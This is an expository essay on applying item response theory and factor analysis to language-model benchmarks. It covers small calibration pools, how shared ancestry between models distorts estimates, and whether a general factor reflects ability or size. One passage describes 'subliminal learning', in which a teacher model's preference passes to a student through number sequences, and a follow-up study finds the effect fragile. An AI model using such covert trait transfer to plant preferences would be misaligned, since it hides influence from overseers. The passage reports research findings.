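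A prior always gives the six-model example a finite estimate, but the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Suppose ln a follows a normal distribution with mean 0. For the same six answers, the best estimate of a is about 1.3 if the standard deviation is 0.5 and about 2.3 if it is 1. The split-half figures can't show which prior is right, because they measure stability. A prior strong enough to give every item the same discrimination would achieve 100% retention but be useless for choosing items.

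Rasch's model gives every item the same discrimination, which can be sensible even when the true discriminations differ. With 81 models, the standard error of a discrimination of 1.5 is 0.37. If the true values have a standard deviation of less than 0.37, an evaluator will make smaller errors on average by using the mean for every item than by estimating each one separately.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used a pool of this size, with answers from 81 models to 398 HarmBench items. They fitted several IRT models to 80% of the answers, predicted the rest, and scored the predictions by log-loss. Log-loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the fitted model gave to the answer that occurred. Lower is better, and giving every answer a 50% probability scores 0.69. The one-parameter model scored 0.330 and the two-parameter model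 0.470, which means they gave the answers that occurred typical probabilities of 72% and 63%.

Overfitting is an obvious explanation, since the 2PL has almost 400 extra parameters, but it is probably not the only one. A three-parameter model has even more parameters and scored 0.322. After Stewart and colleagues removed 100 items about copyrighted text, the 2PL scored 0.293 with the same 81 models, although the two scores come from different items and are only roughly comparable. Stewart and colleagues also used variational inference, one of the tools in Jiang and colleagues' simulation, so the fitting procedure may have contributed. The result need not contradict Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' finding that equal discriminations fit worse, because items may differ in discrimination even when 81 models are too few to estimate the differences well enough for prediction.

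More detailed statistical models need still more data. HarmBench answers in this study were scored on a five-point scale, but Stewart and colleagues reduced the scores to pass or fail. A graded model would have needed several thresholds per item, all estimated from the same 81 AI models. They cite *Large Language Model Benchmarks as Measurement Systems* (2026), by their co-author Preston Botter, for the concern that good predictions don't show that such thresholds are correct, especially when some score levels are rare and the AI models share ancestry. They also cite it on whether analysts can estimate items separately for small groups, such as their 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models. They compared only developers with at least eight models and describe that minimum as a pragmatic rule rather than a validated sample size.

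### Getting more from each item and each model

Evaluators can also bring in evidence from the items' content. An analyst might predict difficulty from features such as length, subject or the number of reasoning steps:

bⱼ = w·xⱼ + eⱼ

Here xⱼ lists the features of item j, w contains their weights, and eⱼ is the part of the difficulty that the features don't explain. Having many items now helps, because they all contribute to estimating the same weights. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) uses a related idea for tests that combine images and text, basing item parameters on the structure of the items as well as on the models' answers.

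How much this helps depends on the size of eⱼ. For the item at b = 0.5, a pool of 48 models gives a standard error of 0.25. A separate prediction from content that was typically off by 0.25 would add as much information as another 48 models, while one that was typically off by 0.5 would add only as much as about 12. The analyst still has to learn the weights from some pool's answers. If long questions are hard for the present models because they handle long texts badly, the weights will reflect that weakness, and the prediction may fail for a model that handles long texts well.

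Takayama and Shimizu try to extract more information from each model's answer. On a multiple-choice item, a model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.95 and a model that gives it 0.55 would both normally choose it and pass. Takayama and Shimizu fit a 2PL to the probabilities, together with pass-or-fail results from models whose probabilities are unavailable. In their simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 pass-or-fail models improved the item estimates slightly more than adding 100 pass-or-fail models did. But adding pass-or-fail models to an already precise set of probabilities made the item estimates worse at first, because the method gives every observation equal weight.

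The simulations behind these gains assumed that the probabilities vary less than passes and fails, and that both have the same expected value. The second assumption failed in Takayama and Shimizu's application, which combined MMLU results from two leaderboards. For the 22 models on both, the pass-or-fail results tended to give higher trait estimates. This happens because a model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every item, for example, scores 60% by probability but 100% if it always chooses its most probable answer. When Takayama and Shimizu converted the probabilities into choices, much of the gap in trait estimates disappeared. Many commercial systems do not provide these probabilities, and systems that reason at length before answering have no simple equivalent, so the method is least useful for some of the most capable models.

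Almost any system can be run repeatedly. If the 2PL were exactly true, repeated runs would be very informative, because enough of them would reveal each model's chance of passing an item and therefore points on the item's curve. In the six-model example, the model at −0.5 might pass a third of the time, which would show that the curve isn't a vertical step.

Real models with the same trait level may have different chances of passing the same item, however, and repeated runs don't average those differences away. Suppose these chances have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance of the average result from N models with R runs each is

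(0.09 + 0.16/R) / N

where 0.09 is the variance between models and 0.16 is the average variance between runs of one model. With 50 models, ten runs each are as informative as single runs of about 118 models. Even unlimited runs are worth no more than single runs of about 139 models. If every model always gives the same answer, the second term is zero and further runs add nothing. Takayama and Shimizu make the general point that repeated queries may reduce noise but do not create new independent respondents.

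### Adaptive testing needs a calibrated pool

Computerised adaptive testing chooses each item according to the examinee's earlier answers. It reduces the number of items a new AI model must answer, but not the number of models needed to calibrate the test. In *Reliable and Efficient*, a Stanford presentation on AI evaluation, evaluators first collect a full response matrix to estimate the items' parameters, and only then test adaptively.

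Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated their method on 75% of their models and tested it on the remaining 25%. About ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full HarmBench score with lower error than ten random ones, and recovered the full ranking with a rank correlation above 0.9. But if 144 models (75% of 192) each answered HarmBench's 296 items, calibration required 42,624 answers. Giving each later model ten items instead of 296 saves 286 answers, so it takes about 149 further models to save as many answers as a new calibration uses. Far fewer new answers are needed if the calibration answers already exist, as they often do on public leaderboards.

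Adaptive testing's advantage over random selection also faded as the tests grew longer. With 50 items, random subsets recovered the full score as well as or better than adaptive testing on five of the eight benchmarks. An evaluator with few models for calibration can therefore use a random subset that is longer than an adaptive test but still shorter than the full benchmark. Random selection doesn't require estimates of how well each item discriminates, which are the least accurate estimates when the pool of models is small.

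## What does shared ancestry do to the estimates?

A larger pool of AI models makes item estimates more precise only if each model adds some independent evidence. Many add little because their developers built them from other models or trained them on similar data. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, point out that most new language models inherit weights or training data from existing ones, and they study the resulting families with methods from population genetics.

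### How models come to resemble one another

Models are most closely related when they share a base model. A developer can take a model whose weights are public, train it further and release the result under a new name. OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B Alpha, for instance, were both built on Mistral 7B and probably keep many of its weaknesses.

Models with separate weights can still share training data from the web. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were each trained on a different version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. When Yax and colleagues grouped models by their outputs, these families were mixed together, while the Llama and Mistral models formed clear clusters.

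Models can also be related through shared post-training data. After initial training on web text, developers train a model on examples of good answers and refusals. Two developers who use the same examples may produce models that refuse the same prompts and miss the same disguised harmful ones, so sharing this data probably matters a great deal for safety tests.

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, and the student can pick up the teacher's mistakes along with its knowledge. The teacher may belong to another company, and nobody has to disclose the link.

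In 2025 Cloud and others reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They prompted a teacher model to love cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student often named cats as its favourite animal. If this were common, removing every mention of a trait from the training data would not stop the trait from spreading.

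*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found the effect fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small added component, whose "rank" limits how much it can learn. A Qwen model mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so 50.4% of the time at rank 32, but only 20.8% at rank 8 and 10.3% at rank 512. The rank 32 figure fell to 12.9% when the researchers tested the model without the system prompt used in fine-tuning. Subliminal learning disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

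Cloud and others had seen stronger and more consistent effects in OpenAI's models, using a fine-tuning service whose methods OpenAI does not publish, so the question is still open for commercial systems. But ordinary distillation on questions like those in the test would be enough to explain why student models resemble their teachers, even without subliminal learning.

### The cost of counting relatives as strangers

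Relatives with similar trait levels can still satisfy the 2PL's assumption that examinees are independent. They violate it if they pass and fail the same items more often than those levels predict. For any item j and any two models, the assumption requires

P(both pass item j | θ₁, θ₂) = Pⱼ(θ₁) Pⱼ(θ₂)

If two models each have a 68% chance of passing an item and their results are independent, both will pass 46% of the time and both will fail 10%. If their results still correlate at 0.5 after the analyst accounts for their trait levels, both will pass 57% of the time and both will fail 21%.

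Analysts can easily overlook the assumption that different models' answers to the same item are independent. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which fits a 2PL to language models, states the assumption of local independence, but that covers only one model's answers to different items.

Survey statisticians measure the cost with the design effect. Suppose the pool consists of families of m models, and any two relatives' results on an item have correlation ρ after accounting for the trait. If one model's result has variance s², the average over a family has variance

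(s²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The bracketed term is the design effect, the factor by which the true variance exceeds the variance calculated by treating the m models as unrelated. With 80 models in 8 families of 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 80 models therefore provide as much information as about 15 unrelated models (80/5.5), and the stated standard errors are too small by a factor of about 2.3 (√5.5).

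| Model pool | ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 families of 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 42 |
| 8 families of 10 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 15 |
| 8 families of 10 | 0.9 | 9.1 | 9 |
| 8 families of 100 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 16 |
| 40 families of 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 53 |

Adding more models from the same families soon does little to improve the estimates. Going from 80 to 800 models in the same 8 families adds about as much information as one unrelated model, whereas spreading 80 models over 40 families instead of 8 more than triples the information.

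Uneven family sizes reduce the effective sample size further. If one family has 45 members and seven others have 5 each, a simple average over the 80 models is less precise than one over 6 unrelated models, because the largest family dominates it. Public leaderboards are probably uneven in this way. Kearns notes that the 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard represent 64 architectures, an average of about 71 models each. If the architectures were families of equal size, those models would be equivalent to about 570 unrelated ones at ρ = 0.1 and about 126 at ρ = 0.5.

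The design effect applies most directly to an item's difficulty, which depends on the overall pass rate. An item's discrimination depends on how stronger models perform on it compared with weaker ones. If a family contains both, whatever its members share on that item partly cancels out in the comparison, so the standard error grows less for discrimination than for difficulty.

### How strong is the resemblance?

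The formula needs a value for ρ, and 0.5 is only an illustration. A ρ of 0.5 would mean that two related models, each with an even chance of passing, get the same result on 75% of items, compared with 50% if their results were independent. Researchers have measured resemblance in several ways, but most of their figures can't be used as ρ.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared mistakes. For every pair of models on each of two leaderboards, the researchers took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard the average was 60%, compared with 33% if wrong choices were random. Among 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard it was 42%, compared with about 13%.

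Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. Suppose every model that misses a question picks the most tempting of three wrong options 75% of the time, independently of the others. Two such models would agree 59% of the time, so models that err independently could produce the HELM average. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher rate, with models that failed a question choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of its 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905. The vote shows that the models fail together, but an IRT model also predicts this for hard items.

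Comparing related models with other pairs gives better evidence. In Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face data, two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions they both got wrong. Sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture added 7.6. Sharing both, a rough measure of common ancestry, therefore raises agreement from about 40% to 54%, but unrelated models already agree 27 points more often than they would by choosing at random. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2.2 points.

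Some pairs of models agree far more often than the average. When both were wrong, two Llama models, one of them adapted to images, gave the same answer 97% of the time. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3, the figure was 99.87%, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. An evaluator who grouped models by developer would put these two in different families.

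Accuracy mattered more than company on HELM. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 74% of their joint errors, up from 60%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend among 130 models. They measured similarity as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

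where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. Their version also uses the probabilities that models give to each option and counts different wrong answers as disagreement. They sorted the models into five bands of accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its band, to exclude direct descent. More accurate models still made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models that had been through instruction tuning, a form of post-training, so shared post-training data is a plausible cause.

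But κ adjusts for the models' accuracy, not the items' difficulty. Suppose two models take a test of two-option questions, and each has a 90% chance of answering each item correctly in one half of the test and a 10% chance in the other half. If their results are otherwise independent, they agree on 82% of the items. Chance agreement for two models with 50% accuracy is 50%, so κ is 0.64 even though the models satisfy the independence assumption. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute to the trend. When the key is wrong, strong models may all choose the right answer and be marked as making the same error.

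Yax and colleagues measured resemblance between models by comparing the text they generate, without scoring any answers. They gave 111 open and 45 closed models the beginnings of mathematics or code passages, sampled many short continuations from each model, and compared the distributions. For five Mistral descendants whose history was public, a tree built from the mathematics passages matched the true family tree. They also used similarity between models to predict benchmark scores. When they fitted the prediction to all families but one and tested it on the remaining family, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.68 on average. This is good evidence that similar models have similar trait levels, but total scores can't show whether related models fail the same items more often than those levels imply. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) instead used wrong answers to sort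 models into a taxonomy.

Anyone with a response matrix could estimate ρ more directly. For each model and item, the analyst subtracts the fitted probability of passing, P, from the result (1 or 0) and divides by √(P(1 − P)) to get a residual. The average product of two models' residuals across items estimates their remaining correlation. The fitted parameters absorb some of the dependence, so this estimate will tend to be low, but it would be closer to the ρ used in the design effect than any published agreement rate.

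### Pupils also share schools and families

Defenders of psychometrics can reply that human examinees are related too. Classmates share teachers and siblings share parents, yet exam boards still calibrate tests on them. This reply has some force, because if the results of 25 classmates correlate at 0.2, a plausible value for school achievement, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8, slightly worse than for the 80 models in 8 families.

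Exam boards can make up for the similarity between classmates by testing more schools. Two hundred classes of 25 contain 5,000 pupils, who provide about as much information as 860 unrelated pupils. AI evaluators can't recruit 200 unrelated model families. Exam boards also know which pupils go to which school, whereas some links between AI models are secret.

The type of dependence probably differs as well. Classmates mainly resemble one another in how much they know, which trait levels can represent. They may also fail the same item because they missed the same lesson, but unless they cheated, two pupils would be very unlikely to give the same wrong answer on 97% of the items they both missed. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's were. Creative tasks are not test items, so this finding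 supports a difference in dependence but doesn't establish it. Models from one developer may well be no more dependent than classmates on average, but variants of one base model can be much closer to copies.

### Tilted items and inherited factors

Related models can also bias the estimates, which is harder to notice than a standard error that is too small. Suppose an item has discrimination 1.5 and difficulty 0.5 for most model families, but difficulty −0.5 for one family that saw similar questions in training. If that family makes up 70% of the pool and all families have the same spread of trait levels, the fitted difficulty will be about −0.2. A model from another family at θ = 0.5 has a 50% chance of passing, but its predicted chance under the fitted curve is 74%. If many items on a test of dangerous capability were biased this way, models from smaller families would look less capable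 than they are.

The pool that Takayama and Shimizu used for MMLU could skew item estimates in this way. Of their 6,544 model entries, 6,465 came only from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 57 only from HELM, and they say the larger source supplies most of the calibration observations. Open models and their many variants therefore largely determine the item difficulties used to score the restricted-access systems in HELM. This is harmless for items that work the same way in both groups.

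Shared ancestry can produce a factor that looks like a trait. Suppose a pool has two families of 40 models each. One family averages +1 on each of two tests and the other averages −1, perhaps because one base model had better training data. Within each family, scores on the two tests are unrelated and have variance 1. Across the whole pool, each test has variance 2 and the covariance is 1, so the tests correlate at 0.5 and a factor analysis would find a common factor. The whole correlation comes from one difference between two base models, but an analyst who counted 80 independent models would give it a standard error of about 0.08.

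Cross-validation may not reveal the effects of shared ancestry. Stewart and colleagues hid individual answers rather than whole model families, so the training data could still include answers to the same item from a model's relatives. An extra dimension could then improve predictions even if it reflected family membership rather than a trait. The researchers acknowledge that their models are clustered by developer and are not independent examinees, and that this may have inflated the developer differences they found on particular items.

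Shared errors do help with one task, comparing two related models. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a safety update changed a model's pass rate on 400 items, and both versions pass about half. If their results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 percentage points. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 2.5 points, because much of the luck in the choice of items affects both versions equally.

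### Correcting for families

The simplest repair is to remove near-duplicates, as Ilić and Gignac did with their leaderboard sample. This makes the remaining models more independent but discards information. In the pool of 8 families of 10, the full 80 models carry about as much information as 15 unrelated ones. Keeping one model per family reduces that to 8, and keeping three per family reduces it to 12. An evaluator who removes models because their outputs are similar may also drop unrelated models that agree because they are accurate.

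Another option is to calibrate the items with one family held out and check how well the resulting curves predict that family's answers. Yax and colleagues held out whole families when they predicted benchmark scores because scores can be highly correlated within a family. Using the same procedure for item parameters would show whether a scale carries over to a new family, but it would not correct the standard errors.

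An analyst can correct those by resampling whole families. With 8 families, the computer draws 8 at random with replacement, keeps every member of each, refits the IRT model, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the fitted difficulties reflects differences between families. This method doesn't require a value for ρ, but with only 8 families, the resulting standard error is itself uncertain by roughly a quarter.

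Family random effects build the dependence into the model:

log-odds of passing = aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ) + uₖⱼ

Here uₖⱼ is family k's advantage or disadvantage on item j, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a variance that the analyst estimates from all families and items together. Letting each family have its own average θ accounts for resemblance in trait levels. The analyst must assign each model to a family and treat all members of a family as equally related. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes the same limitation in linguistics, where family effects capture only part of the dependence between languages because they ignore the structure inside a family. For example, Portuguese is closer to Spanish than to Hindi, though all three are Indo-European.

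Biologists have had a method for this since 1985, when Joseph Felsenstein showed how to compare species whose family tree is known. He assumed that traits drift at random along the branches of the tree, so the expected squared difference between two sister species grows with the branch lengths v₁ and v₂ that separate them from their common ancestor. Dividing their difference by its expected size gives a contrast:

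(x₁ − x₂) / √(v₁ + v₂)

The biologist then replaces the pair with an estimate of their ancestor, weighted toward the species on the shorter branch, and repeats the process down the tree. A tree of n species yields n − 1 independent contrasts, and the biologist correlates those instead of the original values. In the example of two families of 40 models, 78 of the 79 contrasts would be within a family and would show no relation between the two tests. Only one contrast would reflect the difference between the families, so the apparent factor would largely disappear.

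AI models fit this method imperfectly. Yax and colleagues point out that common ancestors such as Mistral 7B are still among the models being tested, whereas the ancestors of living species are usually extinct. This can be handled by placing the ancestor in the tree on a branch of length zero. Mixed descent is harder to handle, because a model may get its weights from one family, its post-training data from another and its refusals from a teacher model in a third, and no tree can represent that. Traits also don't always drift gradually, since a short round of fine-tuning can change how often a model refuses while leaving most of its other outputs unchanged.

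Instead of a tree, an analyst could use a table of pairwise similarities to set how strongly each pair of models' results should correlate. The similarities would have to come from other prompts, as in Yax and colleagues' work. Otherwise the analyst would use the test's answers twice, once to measure similarity and once in the analysis itself. Yax and colleagues built trees and used similarity to predict scores, but they did not use either to correct an item calibration. Stewart and colleagues describe the clustering as a limitation but do not correct for it. Researchers seem to have rarely used these repairs on AI response matrices so far, apart from removing duplicates and holding out families.

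None of these methods can correct for what all the families share. If every developer trains on the same web archive and the archive covers some topic badly, items on that topic will get high difficulty estimates whichever family the analyst leaves out. The analyst could find out that those items are easy only by testing a model trained on different data.

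## Does the common factor show a trait of each model, or differences in size and training?

An AI model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Spearman found the same pattern in people's test scores in 1904 and attributed it to a single factor, general intelligence, or g. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every pair of tests correlates positively, a positive manifold. Researchers have repeatedly found a common factor in language models, and some interpret it as a general ability that each model has to some degree. But most of the samples they study mix small, older models with large, recent ones, and that mixture could produce a common factor by itself.

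### Studies of the common factor

Burnell and others made the first attempt in 2023, with 29 models and 34 tasks from HELM. According to Kearns, the tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, and Burnell and others fitted three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The fit was poor, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.70, while researchers usually want at least 0.90. The CFI is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a factor model no better than one that treats the tasks as unrelated. The comprehension factor also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count, which is the number of values that training adjusts and the usual measure of a model's size.

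*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a much larger pool. Ilić and Gignac cut the 3,862 leaderboard entries to 591, mainly by removing near-duplicates with a clustering program and then dropping models with similar names and equal parameter counts. According to Kearns, the study's 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had expected four abilities from a theory of human intelligence, but they could not fit that structure to the data.

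The reported results are very similar for pools of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, so near-duplicates probably did not create the factor. This is weaker evidence that shared ancestry in general did not create it, because two models with quite different names can have the same base model.

Ruan and others (2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks. The first component, which is the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, accounted for about 80% of the variance. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

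Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors instead of one, using 60 models and 44 tasks. Their tasks were more varied, but their rule for counting factors was also more lenient. They kept factors with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning the factor accounts for more variance than a single test does, and also considered whether the factors together covered 85% of the variance. Haznitrama and colleagues kept only factors that stood out from those in random data. This difference matters when there are few models, because if 60 models took 44 completely unrelated tests, chance alone would push more than a third of the eigenvalues above 1.

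The size of the largest factor also depends on a choice called rotation. As Maimon and colleagues note, the data do not fix the loadings completely, so analysts can rotate the factors to make them easier to interpret. Here are two descriptions of the same four tests:

| | General factor | Contrast factor | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
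| Tests 3 and 4 | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Share of common variance | 88% | 12% | 50% | 50% |

Both descriptions imply the same correlations, 0.73 between tests 1 and 2 (or 3 and 4) and 0.55 between any other pair. Yet an analyst would report a dominant general factor using the left-hand description and two equal abilities using the right-hand one. The positive manifold, meaning that all the tests correlate positively, does not depend on rotation, so it is a firmer finding than the number of factors or their shares of the variance.

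### Kearns's argument that the factor stands in for size

Kearns argues that the common factor is mostly a proxy for parameter count, which ordinary factor analysis leaves out. This objection applies directly to these findings.

His alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes each AI model's position on the factors depend partly on its parameter count n:

f = w ln n + ε

Here w holds one number per factor, which sets how fast that factor rises with size, and ε is what puts a model above or below others of its size. The factors then determine the test scores, as in ordinary factor analysis:

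x′ = Lf + e

The x′ on the left is a transformed score. A raw score can't fall much below the level of guessing or rise above 100%, so it tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow. Kearns straightens the curve with

x′ = ln[(x − c) / (1 − x)]

where x is the raw score and c is the score that guessing would earn. (He also shifts and rescales x′ for each test, which leaves the correlations unchanged.) On a test with four options, c is 0.25, so raw scores of 70%, 90% and 95% become 0.41, 1.87 and 2.64. The improvement from 90% to 95% counts for about half as much as the improvement from 70% to 90%, although it is only a quarter as large in percentage points.

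Kearns applied this to 4,395 open models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles such as tracking shuffled objects and spotting sarcasm. He fitted five factors with and without size, to both raw and transformed scores. The table gives two of his results. RMSEA measures how far the fitted correlations are from the observed ones, allowing for the number of parameters, and lower values mean a better fit. Common variance is the variance that the factors together explain.

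| Scores | Size included | RMSEA | Largest factor's share of common variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 0.088 | 72% |
| Raw | Yes | 0.089 | – |
| Transformed | No | 0.062 | 41% |
| Transformed | Yes | 0.068 | 41% |

The ordinary analysis (first row) gave one dominant factor, and parameter count explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. In the structured model (last row), the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor is illusory and best explained by scale.

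The third row of the table undermines this conclusion. The dominant factor disappeared when Kearns transformed the scores, before he included size. The shares also depend on rotation, so the general dimension may have spread over several factors rather than disappeared. Kearns allows his factors to correlate, and a general ability could reappear in those correlations.

Kearns's stronger evidence comes from the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards fit and penalises complexity:

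AIC = 2d − 2 ln ℓ

where d is the number of parameters, ℓ is the likelihood, and lower is better. With transformed scores, adding size lowered the AIC by about 3,300 at a cost of only five parameters. This is good evidence that size helps to predict scores. But size would do so whether it increased a general ability or affected each subtask separately, so the AIC can't tell these explanations apart.

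Measures of overall fit, including RMSEA and CFI, became slightly worse when Kearns added size, probably because the structured model then had to reproduce 19 more relationships, one between size and each subtask, with only five more coefficients. In his model, size can affect a score only through the factors. The worse fit suggests that size also affects some subtasks directly, which would mean that measurement invariance fails across sizes.

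### How much of the correlation does size explain?

Kearns also tested the role of size more directly. Before fitting any factors, he predicted each subtask's scores from parameter count and subtracted the predictions. The average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so about three-quarters of it remained.

This is roughly what we would expect given how well size predicts the scores. If size were the only thing two subtasks had in common, their correlation would be the product of their correlations with size. To produce a correlation of 0.64, size would need to explain about 64% of the variance in each subtask. In Kearns's data it explains between 12% and 52%, and in Ilić and Gignac's pool it explains 25% of the variance in the general factor.

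What remains need not be a general ability, however. Parameter count leaves out the amount and quality of the training data, and everything a developer does after the initial training. Ruan and others allow for some of this by relating capability to training compute, the total amount of calculation used in training:

capability = t ln(compute) + v

where each model family has its own t and v. Two developers who use the same compute can therefore produce models that differ on every benchmark, because one of them has better data or better methods. A factor that reflected compute and developers' efficiency would still correlate only moderately with parameter count.

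A factor could be a real ability even if model size explained it completely. Children's reading and arithmetic both improve with age, so the two correlate more strongly across a whole school than within a class of nine-year-olds. The older children are still better at both. Ilić and Gignac describe an experiment by Anil and others, who trained Google's PaLM 2 at four sizes and tested it on 27 benchmarks. Performance rose with size, though not linearly on every test. If size improves abilities in this way, an analyst who controls for size also removes some of the variation in ability. Kearns's model has this structure, since it uses size to predict capabilities and capabilities to predict scores.

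Kearns's prediction experiment gives another reason to doubt that the measured capabilities are just size. He hid one subtask at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden subtask to learn how it depended on those capabilities, then predicted the highest 20%. He compared his structured model's predictions with those from principal components, which Ruan and others used, and from parameter count alone.

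| Predictor | Average squared error on the highest scores |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.56 |

Structured capabilities did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the evidence for a real advantage is weak. About 70% of the difference in average error comes from one subtask, which involves working out when somebody could have visited a place. Kearns reports a p-value of 0.64 from a test that does not pair the two methods' errors on each subtask. A paired test on the same figures gives about 0.18, which is still inconclusive.

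Both methods predict better than parameter count alone, by a much larger margin. If the capabilities reflected only size, they would predict no better than size does. But both methods used five dimensions, so the result doesn't show that the largest dimension alone reflects much besides size.

### The same tests in a narrower pool

Restricting a pool to similar models lowers the correlation between tests, as an earlier example showed, and it can also shrink a dominant factor. Suppose two tests depend on the same factor f, and each also has its own independent variation with variance 1:

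x₁ = f + e₁ and x₂ = f + e₂

If f has variance V in the pool, each test has variance V + 1 and the covariance between them is V, so their correlation is

V / (V + 1)

A pool that runs from small models to frontier models might have V = 4. Among frontier models alone, the spread in f might be a quarter as wide, which makes V = 0.25. With ten such tests, the correlation r also fixes the first principal component's share of the variance, which is (1 + 9r)/10:

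| Model pool | V | Correlation between two tests | First component's share, ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small to frontier | 4 | 0.80 | 82% |
| Frontier only | 0.25 | 0.20 | 28% |

Both rows use the same tests, so a figure such as 75% depends on the pool of models as well as the tests. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models, and might have found a much lower figure if they had kept only the strongest twenty.

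Including models with different release dates also widens the range of ability in a pool. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so early models do badly at everything and later ones do well. In his main analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Models' scores on this component rose with release date, from Llama 2 70B Chat in July 2023 to o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, two models that reason at length before answering.

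Krakauer also grouped models by release date, which removes much of this trend. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. He links the fall to the arrival of specialised reasoning models but calls his results provisional. The 64% figure needs particular caution because, with only four models, four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component of about 60% on average by chance. The 92% figure is well above the chance level of a little under 50% for eight models.

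The common factor's share of the variance could also fall because the benchmarks have become too easy. When strong models all score above 90% on a benchmark, their scores hardly vary, and small differences due to formatting or mistakes in the answer key make up more of the remaining variation. Krakauer notes that such a benchmark is useless for factor analysis. To show that abilities had become more specialised, a researcher would need harder tests and a later pool of models with as wide a spread as the earlier one.

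### Differences between models and mechanisms within one

The earlier example of refusals showed that a factor can describe how models differ without describing how any of them works. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical summary of correlated test scores from g as a single capacity that causes those scores. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether the summary is evidence for the capacity.

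Many psychometricians hold what Federiakin calls a causal theory of measurement. On this view, a test measures a trait only if the trait causes the scores, as a table's length causes the reading on a ruler. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argues that data comparing different people may support the claim that differences in the trait cause differences in scores, but that this does not imply the trait is part of how any one person arrives at an answer.

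Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how a common factor could arise without a common capacity. In a version of his idea for AI models, there might be 1,000 small, unrelated skills, such as knowing one fact or one method of proof. Each model has learned some of them. Each test draws on 500 of the skills, picked at random. Any two tests will share about 250, or half of the skills each requires, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. With ten tests, the first component will explain about 55% of the variance. A factor analyst would find a sizable general factor, though each model has only a set of separate skills.

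In *A Manifesto on Psychology as Idiographic Science* (2004), Peter Molenaar argued that the pattern of differences between people matches the pattern of changes within one person only if everyone follows the same statistical process and that process is stable over time. Psychologists can rarely assume that either condition holds.

AI developers could easily violate both conditions. For example, three base models might score 40, 60 and 80 on both a mathematics test and a law test. A developer makes two versions of each, one tuned for mathematics and one for law. Tuning adds 5 points in the chosen subject and subtracts 5 in the other. Across the six versions, the two scores correlate at 0.83, and a factor analysis would produce a strong common factor, even though tuning any one base model raises one score and lowers the other.

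Krakauer suggests that the common factor would be closer to a real mechanism if it came from something the models share, such as the transformer architecture or training to predict the next word. This isn't quite right as stated, because a feature that is identical in every model can't produce a correlation across models. A shared feature could produce one only if it worked better in some models than in others, and researchers would then have to find out what varied.

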